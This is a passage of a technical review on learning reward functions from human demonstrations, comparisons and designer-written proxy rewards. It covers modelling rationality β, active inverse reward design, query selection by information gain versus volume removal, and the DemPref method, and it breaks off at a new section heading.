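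Estimating β also helped with some errors that aren't random. When the simulated demonstrator was both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moments, the fixed assumption led to a regret of 0.37, on a scale where 0 is optimal behaviour and 1 is random. Estimating β reduced this to 0.11, and a perfect model of the two biases reduced it to 0.05. For people who were too optimistic about their luck, estimating β made no difference.

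A learner that can choose between demonstrations and comparisons also needs β to decide which to ask for. In one simulation, the person was far more reliable at comparing (β = 10) than at demonstrating (β = 0.1). The right values mattered a great deal for choosing questions, because a learner that assumed β = 1 for everything underestimated how reliable the comparisons were. In another simulation, the learner assumed β = 10 for a person who was far less reliable at everything, and the main damage came from reading too much into the answers.

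Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study in which seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Estimating β from a person's other answers significantly improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and from a mix of both styles that the learner selected (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), where people were already close to perfect.

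The study supports estimating β, but it did not test whether comparisons overtake demonstrations as people become less reliable. It also made demonstrations hard on purpose. People steered with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and the agent kept sliding if they pressed nothing. For comparisons, they had unlimited time and a count of the steps spent on each colour. The reward function was on the screen throughout, so people did not have to work out what they wanted, and the study did not measure how reliably they demonstrate and compare their own preferences.

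### Which options did the person have?

Even someone who chooses perfectly can mislead a learner that is wrong about which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Demonstrations carry this risk because the learner has to guess which options the person was choosing from.

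To test how much it matters when a robot wrongly guesses a person's options, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who always demonstrated the best path they had across a board with lava. They varied which paths the person had and which ones the robot thought they had, with 24 runs for each type of mismatch. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options. Median regret was zero for every type of mismatch, so most wrong guesses did no harm. Average regret was also close to zero when both sets of paths contained the best one and one set was simply larger.

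Errors were larger when the best path was on the robot's menu but not on the person's. Average regret was 0.23 when the robot's menu included every path on the person's, but 2.06 when each menu contained paths the other lacked, and 24.7 in the worst run. In the second case, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's menu, and the robot then learns the opposite of the truth.

Some wrong guesses come from ordinary habits of thought. In another simulation, the person assumed that a path must end at the square marked as the goal. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so they did not consider it and demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot's regret was 0.67. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot in doubt should assume a larger menu. This makes the worst case less likely, but assuming too many options can also cause mistakes, as it did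 in the peanut example. The simulations also drew most menus at random, which is unlikely to match real people's blind spots.

### Differences people do not notice

People who see both options may still miss what distinguishes them. For example, a hurried judge may like a fluent but subtly misleading answer from a language model as much as a correct one. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by giving each comparison its own β, which depends on how much attention the judge pays to the relevant difference. An even split of votes could then mean that the options are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that most judges missed. Under the usual model, an even split always means the first, but Xing proves that it is impossible to tell which is true from the votes alone.

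When attention is low, the information in an answer falls with the square of β, so halving β leaves about a quarter of the information. Xing also derives a lower bound on the number of answers needed to find out which of two options is better. If their rewards differ by δ and the learner should be right at least 95% of the time, it needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{1.62}{\beta\delta \, \tanh(\beta\delta/2)}$$

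independent answers. For Nora's two routes, where δ = 1, that is at least 4 answers at β = 1 and at least 325 at β = 0.1.

Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking that more data will not correct. Suppose A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair. Yet if each pair comes up equally often, the standard Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A, because B wins more often overall.

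Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. If a single score per model explained the votes, A's margin over B and B's margin over C would determine A's margin over C. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the margins did not fit any set of scores, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, around 0.001 bits per vote after allowing for chance. Xing acknowledges that uneven attention is only one possible cause, because the data pool many voters and many kinds of question.

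### Information per minute

So far each answer has counted as one unit, but a demonstration usually takes longer than a comparison. The judges in Christiano and colleagues' study needed three to five seconds per comparison. At five seconds each, a person can make 24 comparisons in the time of a two-minute demonstration. Those comparisons are worth up to 12.7 bits if 90% of the answers are correct, and up to 4.5 bits if 75% are. A two-minute demonstration that yields 6 bits is far more informative than any single comparison. It also yields more than 24 comparisons at 75% accuracy, but less than 24 comparisons can yield at 90%.

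A learner can include such costs when it decides what to ask. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for robots that chooses among four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no verdicts on a single trajectory. For each kind, the algorithm finds the query with the highest expected information gain and divides that gain by the logarithm of the cost. It then poses the query with the highest result. Fitzgerald and colleagues set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a verdict.

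INQUIRE was tested on four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and placing toppings on a pizza, with 20 queries per run. When the effort of answering was ignored, it usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. In the task without demonstrations, it asked for corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries before switching. When effort was included, it asked for more yes-or-no verdicts. Averaged over the tasks, it learned better than robots that used only one kind of feedback. Its advantage was clearest when every query had to start from the same state, where a second demonstration adds little to the first.

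These results depend on the conditions most favourable to demonstrations, since the simulated teacher never erred and INQUIRE used a β of 20 for every kind of feedback. The costs were illustrative rather than measured, and dividing by their logarithm considerably reduces their effect. A demonstration costs twice as much as a comparison but needs to provide only 30% more information to be chosen, whereas a learner that maximised information per unit of cost would require 100% more.

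Demonstrations did better still in later simulations by one of INQUIRE's developers. In *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, Callaghan (2023) had an error-free teacher teach a robot to arrange all the toppings on a pizza. When the robot's reward function had the same form as the teacher's, the robot scored 0.999 out of 1 after 20 queries with demonstrations alone, and between 0.67 and 0.84, depending on the form, with comparisons alone. However, the score measured how closely the robot's pizza resembled the teacher's ideal one, which is what a demonstration shows, and not whether the robot could rank two flawed pizzas. Callaghan also warns against relying on demonstrations alone, because the scores do not reflect the teacher's effort and frustration.

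A learner can also use query costs to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract each query's cost from its expected information gain and stop once the result is negative for every query. This requires someone to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth.

Demonstrations can also be worth the effort for reasons other than what they reveal about the reward. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that plans over a series of tasks, such as packing objects from a conveyor belt. For each task, the robot can ask the person to teach it a skill by demonstration, ask how they want the task done, or leave the task to them. A demonstration that takes a lot of effort is worthwhile if the robot can reuse the skill on many later tasks. If the teaching keeps failing, the robot hands the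 task to the person. The total cost, which included the person's effort and the robot's failures, was 12 to 20% lower than with the best alternative method in simulation and 23% lower with a physical robot.

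## Asking designers to compare reward functions: active inverse reward design

People who build agents often start by writing a proxy reward instead of collecting demonstrations or comparisons. They watch what the agent does with it and adjust the weights until the agent behaves well. Jeon and colleagues treat the finished proxy as a choice from all the rewards the designer could have written. Under this interpretation, the proxy reveals about as much as a demonstration. Active inverse reward design splits the work into smaller choices that can reveal more.

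### A written reward as a demonstration

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target along dirt paths and keep off the grass. She writes a proxy reward that works wherever she tests the robot. Later the robot comes across lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her proxy gives it an arbitrary weight, and a robot that takes the proxy literally may drive through it.

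They propose that the robot should instead infer the true reward from the proxy. Their assumption is that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, the one they had in mind at the time. If the true weights are w*, the probability that the designer writes a proxy with weights w̃ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[w^* \cdot \Phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w]\right)}{\sum_{w'} \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[w^* \cdot \Phi(\xi) \mid w']\right)}$$

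The expectation is the average true reward of the trajectories ξ that the robot would follow in the training environment if it optimised w̃. The sum is over every proxy the designer could have written. This is the noisy choice formula again, with proxies as the options.

A proxy affects this probability only through the behaviour it produces in training. Alice's weight on lava carries no information because any weight would have produced the same path on a board without lava. The way her proxy ranks the paths the robot did not take does not matter either. If Alice makes no errors, her proxy shows that the resulting path is at least as good as any path another proxy would have produced. She could have shown the same thing by demonstrating the path.

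One of the approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use applies this equivalence directly. The exact sum takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to plan again with a different proxy for each term. Instead, the robot can work out the best behaviour under Alice's proxy, pretend that it has seen β demonstrations of that behaviour, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A more reliable designer has a higher β, so her proxy counts as more demonstrations.

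The robot's updated beliefs show which parts of the reward are still uncertain, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to make the robot cautious. It drew several candidate rewards from those beliefs and planned for the worst of them at each step. They tested it on simulated boards that had only dirt, grass and targets in training but included 5% lava in the test. The cautious robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that followed the proxy literally, even when it had only 50 raw sensor readings per square and no feature for lava. Both robots did much worse when the proxy relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, partly because the classifier could label lava as a target.

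The drawback of this caution is that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava if both were new to it. It could learn which is good and which is bad only with more information from Alice, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to solving this problem.

### Three flights

Mindermann and colleagues designed such questions. In their example, Alice is building an agent that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. The training environment contains three flights. The details below fit the choices she makes.

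| Price | Layover | Overnight | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | yes | yes | −14 |
| $7 | no | yes | −10 |
| $8 | yes | no | −13 |

Alice first writes a proxy with only a weight of −1 per dollar, and the agent buys the $6 flight. She sees that the $7 flight is better because it is nonstop, so she adds a weight of −5 per layover. The agent now buys the $7 flight, which is the best of the three, and Alice thinks she is finished. But she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, because the $6 and $7 flights were both overnight and comparing them didn't remind her. If the next search offers a nonstop overnight flight for $4 and a nonstop daytime flight for $6, the agent will buy the overnight one, with a regret of 1.

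Inverse reward design alone would not have revealed the omission. Suppose the agent knows everything about Alice's preferences except whether her overnight penalty is $0 or $3, which it considers equally likely. Suppose also that she could have written any of three proxies, each leading to a different flight. At β = 1, she would write the one that leads to the $7 flight 98% of the time if she did not mind flying overnight, and 94% of the time if she did. Her proxy therefore barely changes the agent's belief in the true $3 penalty, lowering it from 50% to 49% because the $7 flight is itself overnight.

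In active inverse reward design, the agent gives Alice two ready-made proxies and asks which is better for these three flights. Both ignore layovers. One penalises only price and leads to the $6 flight. The other also penalises overnight flights, say by $3, and leads to the $8 flight. Alice picks the second because her reward is −13 for the $8 flight and −14 for the $6 flight. Both flights have a layover, so her answer shows that she would pay more than $2 to avoid flying overnight, which is enough for the agent to buy the right ticket in the next search. With the same two hypotheses and β = 1, she would give this answer 73% of the time if she minded overnight flights and 12% of the time if she did not, so the agent's belief in the true penalty rises from 50% to 86%.

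Alice has already rejected the price-only proxy, and she would not settle for the other one either, because she knows she dislikes layovers. The question works because neither proxy accounts for that dislike, so the best flight is not among the options.

### Outcomes and orderings

Comparing proxies two at a time can reveal more in total than picking the best one. If a designer who never errs picks the best of n proxies, there are n possible outcomes. Mindermann and colleagues point out that if she compares them two at a time, her answers can establish a complete order, and there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. For three proxies, that makes 6 possible orders, compared with 3 possible choices of the best. For ten proxies, it makes 3,628,800 compared with 10, so the answers can provide up to 21.8 bits of information rather than 3.3.

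The larger number is an upper limit because many proxies lead to the same behaviour, and no answer can rank those. Some orderings are also impossible if the true reward is a weighted sum. For example, a flight that lies exactly halfway between two others on every feature can't be better than both.

Ranking proxies also takes many answers. Sorting ten proxies in pairs can require 22 or more comparisons, while picking the best of ten takes one answer. That answer gives up to 3.3 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit for a choice between two. Small menus therefore reveal less per answer, and their advantage appears only after the designer has answered several questions.

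### How the algorithm builds a question

Before the first question, the algorithm draws a pool of proxies at random (100 in one of the main experiments) and plans the behaviour that each would produce in the training environment. A small pool is enough because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. This overlap is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, but here it lets the algorithm discard most proxies and still have most behaviours to ask about. The true reward does not have to be in the pool, because the algorithm keeps a separate and much longer list of candidates for it.

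Each menu starts with one random proxy from the pool. The algorithm tries adding each remaining proxy, calculates the expected information gain about the true reward, and keeps the best addition. It repeats this until the menu is full. For a menu of five from a pool of 100, this takes 390 calculations, while checking every possible menu would take about 75 million. Adding one proxy at a time can miss the best combination, but in the experiments it worked as well as a search through 10,000 random menus.

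After Alice answers, the algorithm updates the probability of every candidate true reward. It uses the formula from inverse reward design, except that the sum now covers only the proxies on the menu, which takes much less computation. The menu also gives the algorithm the exact options she had, so it avoids the wrong guesses about options that led some of Freedman and colleagues' simulated robots to wrong conclusions.

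Even a short menu of proxies can be hard to choose from if they differ in many ways and each has some advantages. Mindermann and colleagues therefore designed a second kind of question, the feature query, in which Alice sets a few weights herself and the algorithm fixes the rest. In the three-flight example, the algorithm could fix the weight on price at −1 and the weight on layovers at 0, and give her a slider for the overnight penalty. The agent buys the $6 flight if the penalty is below $2 and the $8 flight if it is above $2. Alice would set the penalty above $2, but whether she chooses $3 or $9 makes no difference, because the update depends only on which flight the agent buys.

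The algorithm chooses which weights Alice should set by adding one feature at a time, again according to information gain. It then adjusts the fixed weights in small steps to make the question more informative. To keep the calculation manageable, it treats a single slider as a menu of nine settings and three sliders as one of 27 combinations. Choosing a feature query took at most a few seconds on one graphics processor.

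### What the simulations found

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent chose among 100 flights, each described by 20 random features. In the other, it moved around a ten-by-ten grid with walls and 20 objects, some to approach and others to avoid. The algorithm usually considered a million candidate true rewards. After each of 20 questions about a single training environment, the researchers measured the agent's regret in 100 new environments.

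To test the effect of menu size, they compared random menus of 2, 10 and 50 proxies with full inverse reward design, in which the simulated designer chose from all 10,000 proxies every time. For this experiment they also cut the list of candidate true rewards to 10,000. After the first question, larger menus led to lower regret. But after as few as five questions, a smaller menu did better than the full one.

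The full menu of 10,000 proxies loses its lead because the first choice from it already comes close to identifying the best behaviour in the training environment, and asking again mostly produces the same answer. A small random menu usually leaves the best behaviour out, so the answer ranks inferior ones. Larian and colleagues found a similar reversal between demonstrations and comparisons, but on their board it took more than twenty answers. The full menu probably lost its lead sooner because every query repeated the same question.

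Menus of five that the algorithm selected also led to much lower regret than random menus of five or full inverse reward design. The advantage over random menus grew with later questions, probably because a random menu seldom tests the little that is still uncertain. Since large menus do best at the start and small ones later, Mindermann and colleagues suggest starting with a large menu and shrinking it, though they did not try it. INQUIRE followed a similar pattern, often asking for one demonstration and then switching to comparisons.

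Questions about linear proxies can also reveal a nonlinear reward. Suppose Alice dislikes an overnight flight with a layover more than the sum of the two separate penalties, because she would have to sleep at the airport. No weighted sum of the two features captures this, but she can still say which of two flights is better, even if each was chosen using a linear proxy. Mindermann and colleagues tested this with a true reward containing hundreds of such interactions. Feature queries with a single slider still led to lower regret than randomly chosen queries or full inverse reward design.

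However, the algorithm's list of candidates had to include rewards with interactions. When it assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident but its regret stayed high. The entropy of an agent's beliefs measures uncertainty only among the rewards it considers, so low entropy does not show that the agent has found the right one.

The simulations favoured the method in other ways too. The designer's answers followed the choice formula exactly, with the same β of 0.5 that the algorithm assumed. The answers were also reliable, because the rewards were large. With 20 weights between −9 and 9, two random flights differ in true reward by about 26 on average, and a designer with β = 0.5 picks the better one about 97% of the time. People would probably do worse with 20 features to consider. The true reward was also always on the list of candidates. Finding one entry among a million takes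 only about 20 bits of information, so recovering the true reward completely, as Mindermann and colleagues report the method often did, is much easier than measuring 20 weights precisely.

### Why not just show her two flights?

If only the resulting behaviour matters, the agent could skip the proxies and ask Alice to compare the $6 flight with the $8 flight. The update would be the same unless outcomes depend on chance, in which case a question about two proxies compares two gambles. Mindermann and colleagues give several reasons for asking about rewards anyway.

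"Active Inverse Reward Design" argues that good questions are easier to find among rewards, because there are usually far fewer weights than ways to behave. This is plausible, but the paper leaves the comparison with trajectory questions to later work. Asking only about rewards also excludes some behaviours, since a proxy reward can present a trajectory to the designer only by making it the best one available. Suppose Nora, the cyclist, had a fourth route that took 25 minutes with one kilometre in traffic. Both figures would be exactly halfway between those of the river path and the main road, so no weights would make it better than both, and an agent that optimised linear proxies would never single it out.

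They also argue that designers who understand the features could set weights directly, without looking at behaviour. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give some reason to doubt this. They asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between two reward functions on behalf of an expert. The agent's task, on a small grid, was to spend as little time hungry as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants could see both functions and the expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with videos. They picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

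Success rose to 93% when participants also saw a score for how well each function's ranking of trajectories matched the expert's. When there are no ties, the score is the share of pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Adding a chart of the rankings raised success to 95%. So even specialists find it hard to judge a reward function by reading it, and information about behaviour helped them. But someone has to rank trajectories before the score can be calculated, and an algorithm could learn a reward directly from that ranking. The study also did not test Mindermann and colleagues' main proposal, to show the designer what the agent would do under each proxy.

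Mindermann and colleagues also expect the resulting trajectories to be easier to judge than random ones, because each is optimal for some reward and so makes sense as an attempt at something. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *CRED*, where 25 people compared robot trajectories in a tabletop task and a delivery task. Some pairs showed the best trajectories under two different candidate rewards, in an environment the algorithm had designed to bring out the difference. Other pairs came from random movements in random environments. The median rating for ease of choosing, on a seven-point scale, was 6 for the first kind and 4.5 for the second.

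The random trajectories did not have to reach the goal, which may explain part of the gap. More importantly, participants in this study saw only trajectories, not reward functions. An algorithm can therefore use candidate reward functions to generate sensible behaviours and still ask people about the behaviours.

The slider lets Alice choose among hundreds of rewards at once, which a pair of trajectories can't do. Its benefit depends on how many different behaviours those rewards produce. In the example with three flights, when layovers were ignored, every setting led to one of only two flights.

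### Using more than one environment

An advantage of a reward function over a trajectory is that the agent can try it in another environment. Active inverse reward design does not use this advantage, because all its questions concern the same training environment. It therefore cannot learn the weight of a feature absent from that environment, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge. If the agent already knows that avoiding a layover is worth $5 to her, even a complete ranking of the three flights in the example only narrows the overnight penalty to between $2 and $6.

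Designers can instead write a separate proxy reward for each of several environments. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, combine these proxies by multiplying their probabilities under the inverse reward design formula. In studies with a grid task and a robot arm, they compared this with the usual practice of writing one reward that works in all the environments. Writing separate rewards took people 51% less time on average, and the combined result led to 70% less regret in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

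These studies involved real people, but in the grid study Ratner and colleagues showed them the best path and asked them to find weights that would produce it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well people can specify a goal that exists only in their heads. Since the designer still writes a proxy for the best behaviour in each environment, their method is closer to giving several demonstrations than to comparing suboptimal behaviours.

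In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) let the robot, rather than the designer, propose the next environment by estimating which one would reveal most about the true reward. They tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among obstacles and other cars. The robot tended to propose unusual situations in which the current reward led to bad driving, so designers could correct the reward before deployment. This improved the car's behaviour in new environments faster.

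*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines several environments with comparisons between proxies. The agent collects a batch of environments as it works. The algorithm then builds one menu of proxies for the whole batch, and the person says which proxy is best in each environment. After one or more menus, the updated beliefs carry over to the next batch.

In simulations on a 12-by-12 grid, ordinary active inverse reward design came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 answers but never identified the true reward exactly. The batch version identified it after 10 answers, or a single menu, when the batch contained ten environments. Asking about new environments was more useful than asking again about familiar ones. With five environments per batch, the algorithm needed 15 answers if it moved to a new batch after every menu, and 30 if it kept each batch for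 five menus.

The person still has to answer once for every environment. Liampas also tried asking for one overall answer per batch, but the agent's beliefs then never converged on a single reward. A proxy can be the best option in one environment and the worst in another, so an overall answer is hard to give and to interpret.

The agent acts before it has learned the full reward, so Liampas also made it cautious. In the version that worked best, the agent estimates each state's reward under several candidate reward functions and subtracts the variance from the average. Its behaviour was safer in that the reward it earned depended less on which candidate was true. But early on, its routes were so cautious that it gave up much of the available reward. This is the pot-of-gold problem again, and it faded only once the agent was almost certain of the true reward.

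In a final experiment, Liampas introduced new features with each of six batches of ten answers, to imitate an agent that keeps encountering things its designer did not foresee. The agent reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, before the last features had appeared, so it cannot have learned from those answers how much the person cared about those features. It probably succeeded anyway because the algorithm was searching a fixed list of candidate rewards. Once the weights on the familiar features match only one entry, that entry also supplies the weights on the features the agent has not yet seen. Real preferences do not come from such a list, so an agent that encounters lava for the first time would still have to ask the person about it.

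## Choosing which comparisons to ask, and whether demonstrations should come first

Most randomly chosen pairs of behaviours make poor questions, and they become less informative as the agent learns. Suppose a reward has two features, and the answers so far have narrowed the direction of the true weights to an arc of 10°. Another error-free comparison helps only if its boundary passes through that arc, because otherwise the agent could have predicted the answer. A boundary at a random angle passes through it about once in 18 attempts.

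If an agent can always find a pair whose boundary halves the remaining arc, seven answers narrow the full circle to less than 3°, whereas seven random comparisons leave 45° on average. Such a pair often doesn't exist, but careful selection can still save many questions. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), an algorithm picked 20 pairs from a fixed dataset to tune an automatic controller. On average, the controller performed about as well as one tuned on 280 pairs.

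Ideally the agent would plan the whole series of questions and allow for every possible answer. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that this is NP-hard in general, so it becomes unmanageable for all but small problems. His robots therefore choose greedily, finding the best next question, asking it and then repeating the process. This still requires a way to measure which question is best.

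### Volume removal

In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed a measure called volume removal. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each candidate set of weights, and these probabilities add up to 1. After an answer, the agent multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have answered that way. The volume removed is the amount by which the total falls below 1. If the person never errs, this is the share of candidates that the answer rules out.

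Let p_a be the probability of answer a, averaged over all candidates. That answer leaves a total of p_a and so removes 1 − p_a. The expected volume removed is therefore

$$\sum_a p_a (1 - p_a) = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2$$

With two options, the expected volume removed is at most 0.5, which it reaches when both answers are equally likely. The formula doesn't depend on why the answer is hard to predict. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a question with two identical options therefore reaches this maximum. If Nora's app shows her the main road twice, she has to pick at random, so the expected volume removed is 0.5. But her answer halves the probability of every candidate, so once the app rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, they are the same as before.

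Volume removal can even rank this question above a useful one. Suppose Nora would answer another question without error, and 30% of the candidates predict one answer and 70% the other. Her answer would give 0.88 bits of information, but its expected volume removed is only 0.42.

Volume removal still worked in early experiments, which Bıyık attributes to imperfect search. The program that searches for a question adjusts a pair of trajectories until no small change improves the score, and it usually stops before the two become identical.

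### Questions that people can answer

Expected information gain solves this problem because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty. Two identical options score zero, the lowest possible value.

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that considers every merging speed from 20 to 30 mph equally likely to be its passenger's favourite. It could divide this range in half by asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph is better, or by asking about 20 and 30 mph, which is far easier to answer. Volume removal gives both questions the top score of 0.5. If each mile per hour away from the preferred speed lowers the reward by 1, and β = 1, the information gain is 0.007 bits for the first question and 0.76 bits for the second.

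In simulations of four tasks, robots learned the weights faster when they chose questions by information gain than by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues also tested both measures with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks and with 12 people on a physical Fetch robot. For each task, people answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each measure. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005), and in the two simulated tasks they less often said that they could not tell the options apart. At the end, they also preferred the trajectory based on the weights learned through information gain (p < 0.05).

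The simulations included a version with a third answer, "about equal". Adding this answer reduced the number of wrong answers, and identical options no longer had the highest possible volume removal. But with the settings in these simulations, identical options still score 0.64, because the person might give any of the three answers. A question where one option is always clearly better scores at most 0.5, because nobody answers "about equal". So even with the third answer, volume removal can favour questions that are hard to answer.

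### Choosing questions for a neural network

To calculate information gain, an agent needs many reward functions sampled from its current belief. Sampling is easy when the reward function has a handful of weights, but harder when it is a neural network with thousands or more. A common shortcut is to train several networks and ask about the pair of behaviours on which they disagree most.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead let the network's parameters vary in only 200 directions. In this smaller space, they use an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing estimate and its uncertainty, to update the belief after each answer without revisiting earlier ones. In 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the method predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives. It ran about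 five times faster than an ensemble of five networks and over 40 times faster than the slowest method.

Selecting questions did not always work better than choosing them at random. Zhou and Biyik tried selecting them by information gain, disagreement and entropy (a measure of unpredictability). Information gain was the only criterion that did at least as well as random choice for all five methods.

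More accurate reward models also did not lead to better agents, since agents performed about equally well whichever of the five methods their rewards came from. Most of the answers in these tests came from a simulated person. When the answers came from crowd workers, whose preferences differed, none of the methods predicted them well.

### One demonstration, then comparisons

Even a well-chosen comparison gives at most one bit, so the agent needs many of them to find roughly the right region of weights. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) uses demonstrations for this first step. Its method, DemPref, turns one or more demonstrations into a starting belief about the weights, then refines that belief with selected comparisons. The first version selected comparisons by volume removal, and Bıyık and colleagues later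 switched to information gain.

If P(w) is the belief before any data and the person demonstrates trajectories ξ₁ to ξₙ, the starting belief is

$$b(w) \propto P(w)\, \exp\left(\beta_D \, w \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi(\xi_i)\right)$$

where β_D is the person's rationality coefficient for demonstrations. Weights under which the demonstrations score highly become more likely. Unlike the noisy choice formula, this expression does not divide by a sum over the alternatives. That saves computation, but the result then depends on where each feature has its zero point. If Nora's app used raw minutes and kilometres, her 30-minute ride along the river would count as evidence that she likes long rides. If it measured each route against the average of her three options, the same ride would correctly count as evidence that she dislikes traffic.

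In simulations by Palan and colleagues, one demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. They measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights. One demonstration and 10 comparisons gave as good a match as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in a reaching task with a simulated Fetch arm.

More demonstrations did not always help. In the reaching task, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the task being harder to control, which lowered the quality of the demonstrations. The missing sum may also have contributed. Without it, the starting belief concentrates, as demonstrations accumulate, on weights that point in the same direction as the demonstrated features, and these can differ from the true weights even if every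 demonstration is perfect.

Palan and colleagues also tried adding a third option to each question, starting with the demonstration. The person ranks all three trajectories, and the top-ranked one becomes the third option in the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving task, after a poor demonstration, it took well over 25 ordinary questions to learn as much as from 10 of these.

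The full ranking matters because it includes the order of the two losing trajectories. In a separate test, ranking three options taught the robot as much as picking the best of five. This is plausible because three options can be ranked in six ways, while a choice from five has only five outcomes.

### The Fetch study

Fifteen people then trained a physical Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and keeping its arm low. Each person used both inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Palan and colleagues chose these numbers so that both systems would learn roughly equally well from a simulated person. The participants gave the demonstrations with a keyboard and afterwards watched the robot do the task in an altered setting.

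Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and they preferred to use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). Many of the robots trained only on demonstrations did not attempt to reach the goal. Several put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle and stayed away altogether when it was closer to them than in training.

People did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.30), even though many had trouble steering the robot for the demonstrations. The computer took about 45 seconds to prepare each comparison, and several people complained about the wait.

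The study is good evidence for adding comparisons to demonstrations, but it does not show that demonstrations should come first, because nobody used comparisons alone or gave the demonstration at the end.

### A theorem about the order

Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that demonstrations should come first. Write D for the demonstrations, a* for the answers to questions that the robot selects after seeing them, and ã for the answers to questions that it selects without them. I(w; X) is the information that X gives about the weights, and a vertical bar means "once the robot already knows". The proof then takes one line:

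$$I(w; D, a^*) = I(w; D) + I(w; a^* \mid D) \ge I(w; D) + I(w; \tilde a \mid D) = I(w; D, \tilde a)$$

The demonstrations contribute the same amount of information whether they come before or after the comparisons. But a robot that has already seen them can still ask any question it would have asked without them, and may find a better one.

For example, the household robot might receive one comparison and one demonstration of A, its best behaviour. Before the demonstration, all three pairs look equally informative, because each would halve the circle of possible weights. If the robot asks about A and B, the later demonstration also shows that A is better than B, so the comparison adds nothing and an arc of 116.6° remains. If the robot sees the demonstration first, it knows that only the order of B and C is still open, so it asks about those two and 63.4° remain.

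The proof is sound for a single question, or for a robot that plans its whole series of questions perfectly. But DemPref selects its questions greedily, and a greedy series can be worse than one selected before the demonstration. Suppose eight equally likely reward functions remain after the demonstration, and the robot can ask two of three available questions. One question splits the candidates four against four. Each of the other two separates three of the first four candidates from the remaining five, but not the same three. The greedy robot asks the even split first. If the answer leaves the last four candidates, neither of the other questions can distinguish between them, so the robot gains only 1.41 bits on average from its two questions. The two uneven questions would have given it 1.75 bits on average, and the robot might have selected them before the demonstration, when more candidates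 were possible.

In practice the order seems to make little difference. Bıyık and colleagues simulated four tasks 100 times each, with one demonstration and up to 15 comparisons. The learned weights were consistently but only slightly closer to the true ones when the demonstration came first. Leaving out the demonstration reduced accuracy much more than changing the order, especially when there were few comparisons.

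The theorem also assumes that the person would give the same demonstration at any point. But after watching the robot in a dozen comparisons, the person may have learned what it can do, or what they themselves want, and may then give a better demonstration. The robot might also use earlier answers to decide where a demonstration should start. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that once the robot actively chooses more than one kind of question, the best order may depend on how informative each question is and how much effort it takes to answer.

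### When the demonstrator was not paying attention

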